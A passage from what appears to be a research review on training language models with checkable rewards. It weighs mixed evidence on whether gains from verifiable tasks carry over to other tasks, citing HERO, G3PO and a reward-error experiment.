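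This gap would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to others, but the evidence for that is mixed. Tao and colleagues found that HERO outperformed both the check alone and the reward model alone, whether the training problems were easy to check, hard to check or a mixture. This suggests that training on easily checked problems can help with the others, at least within mathematics. Pronesti and colleagues report that G3PO's benefits extended to open-ended medical questions, though a single judging model graded the answers.

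Other results are less encouraging. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the binary reward greatly improved accuracy on the training task but barely changed it on other datasets. A faulty check can also damage skills that training didn't target. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which errors in a mathematics reward cut a small model's score on a general science test from 73.9% to 43.9%.
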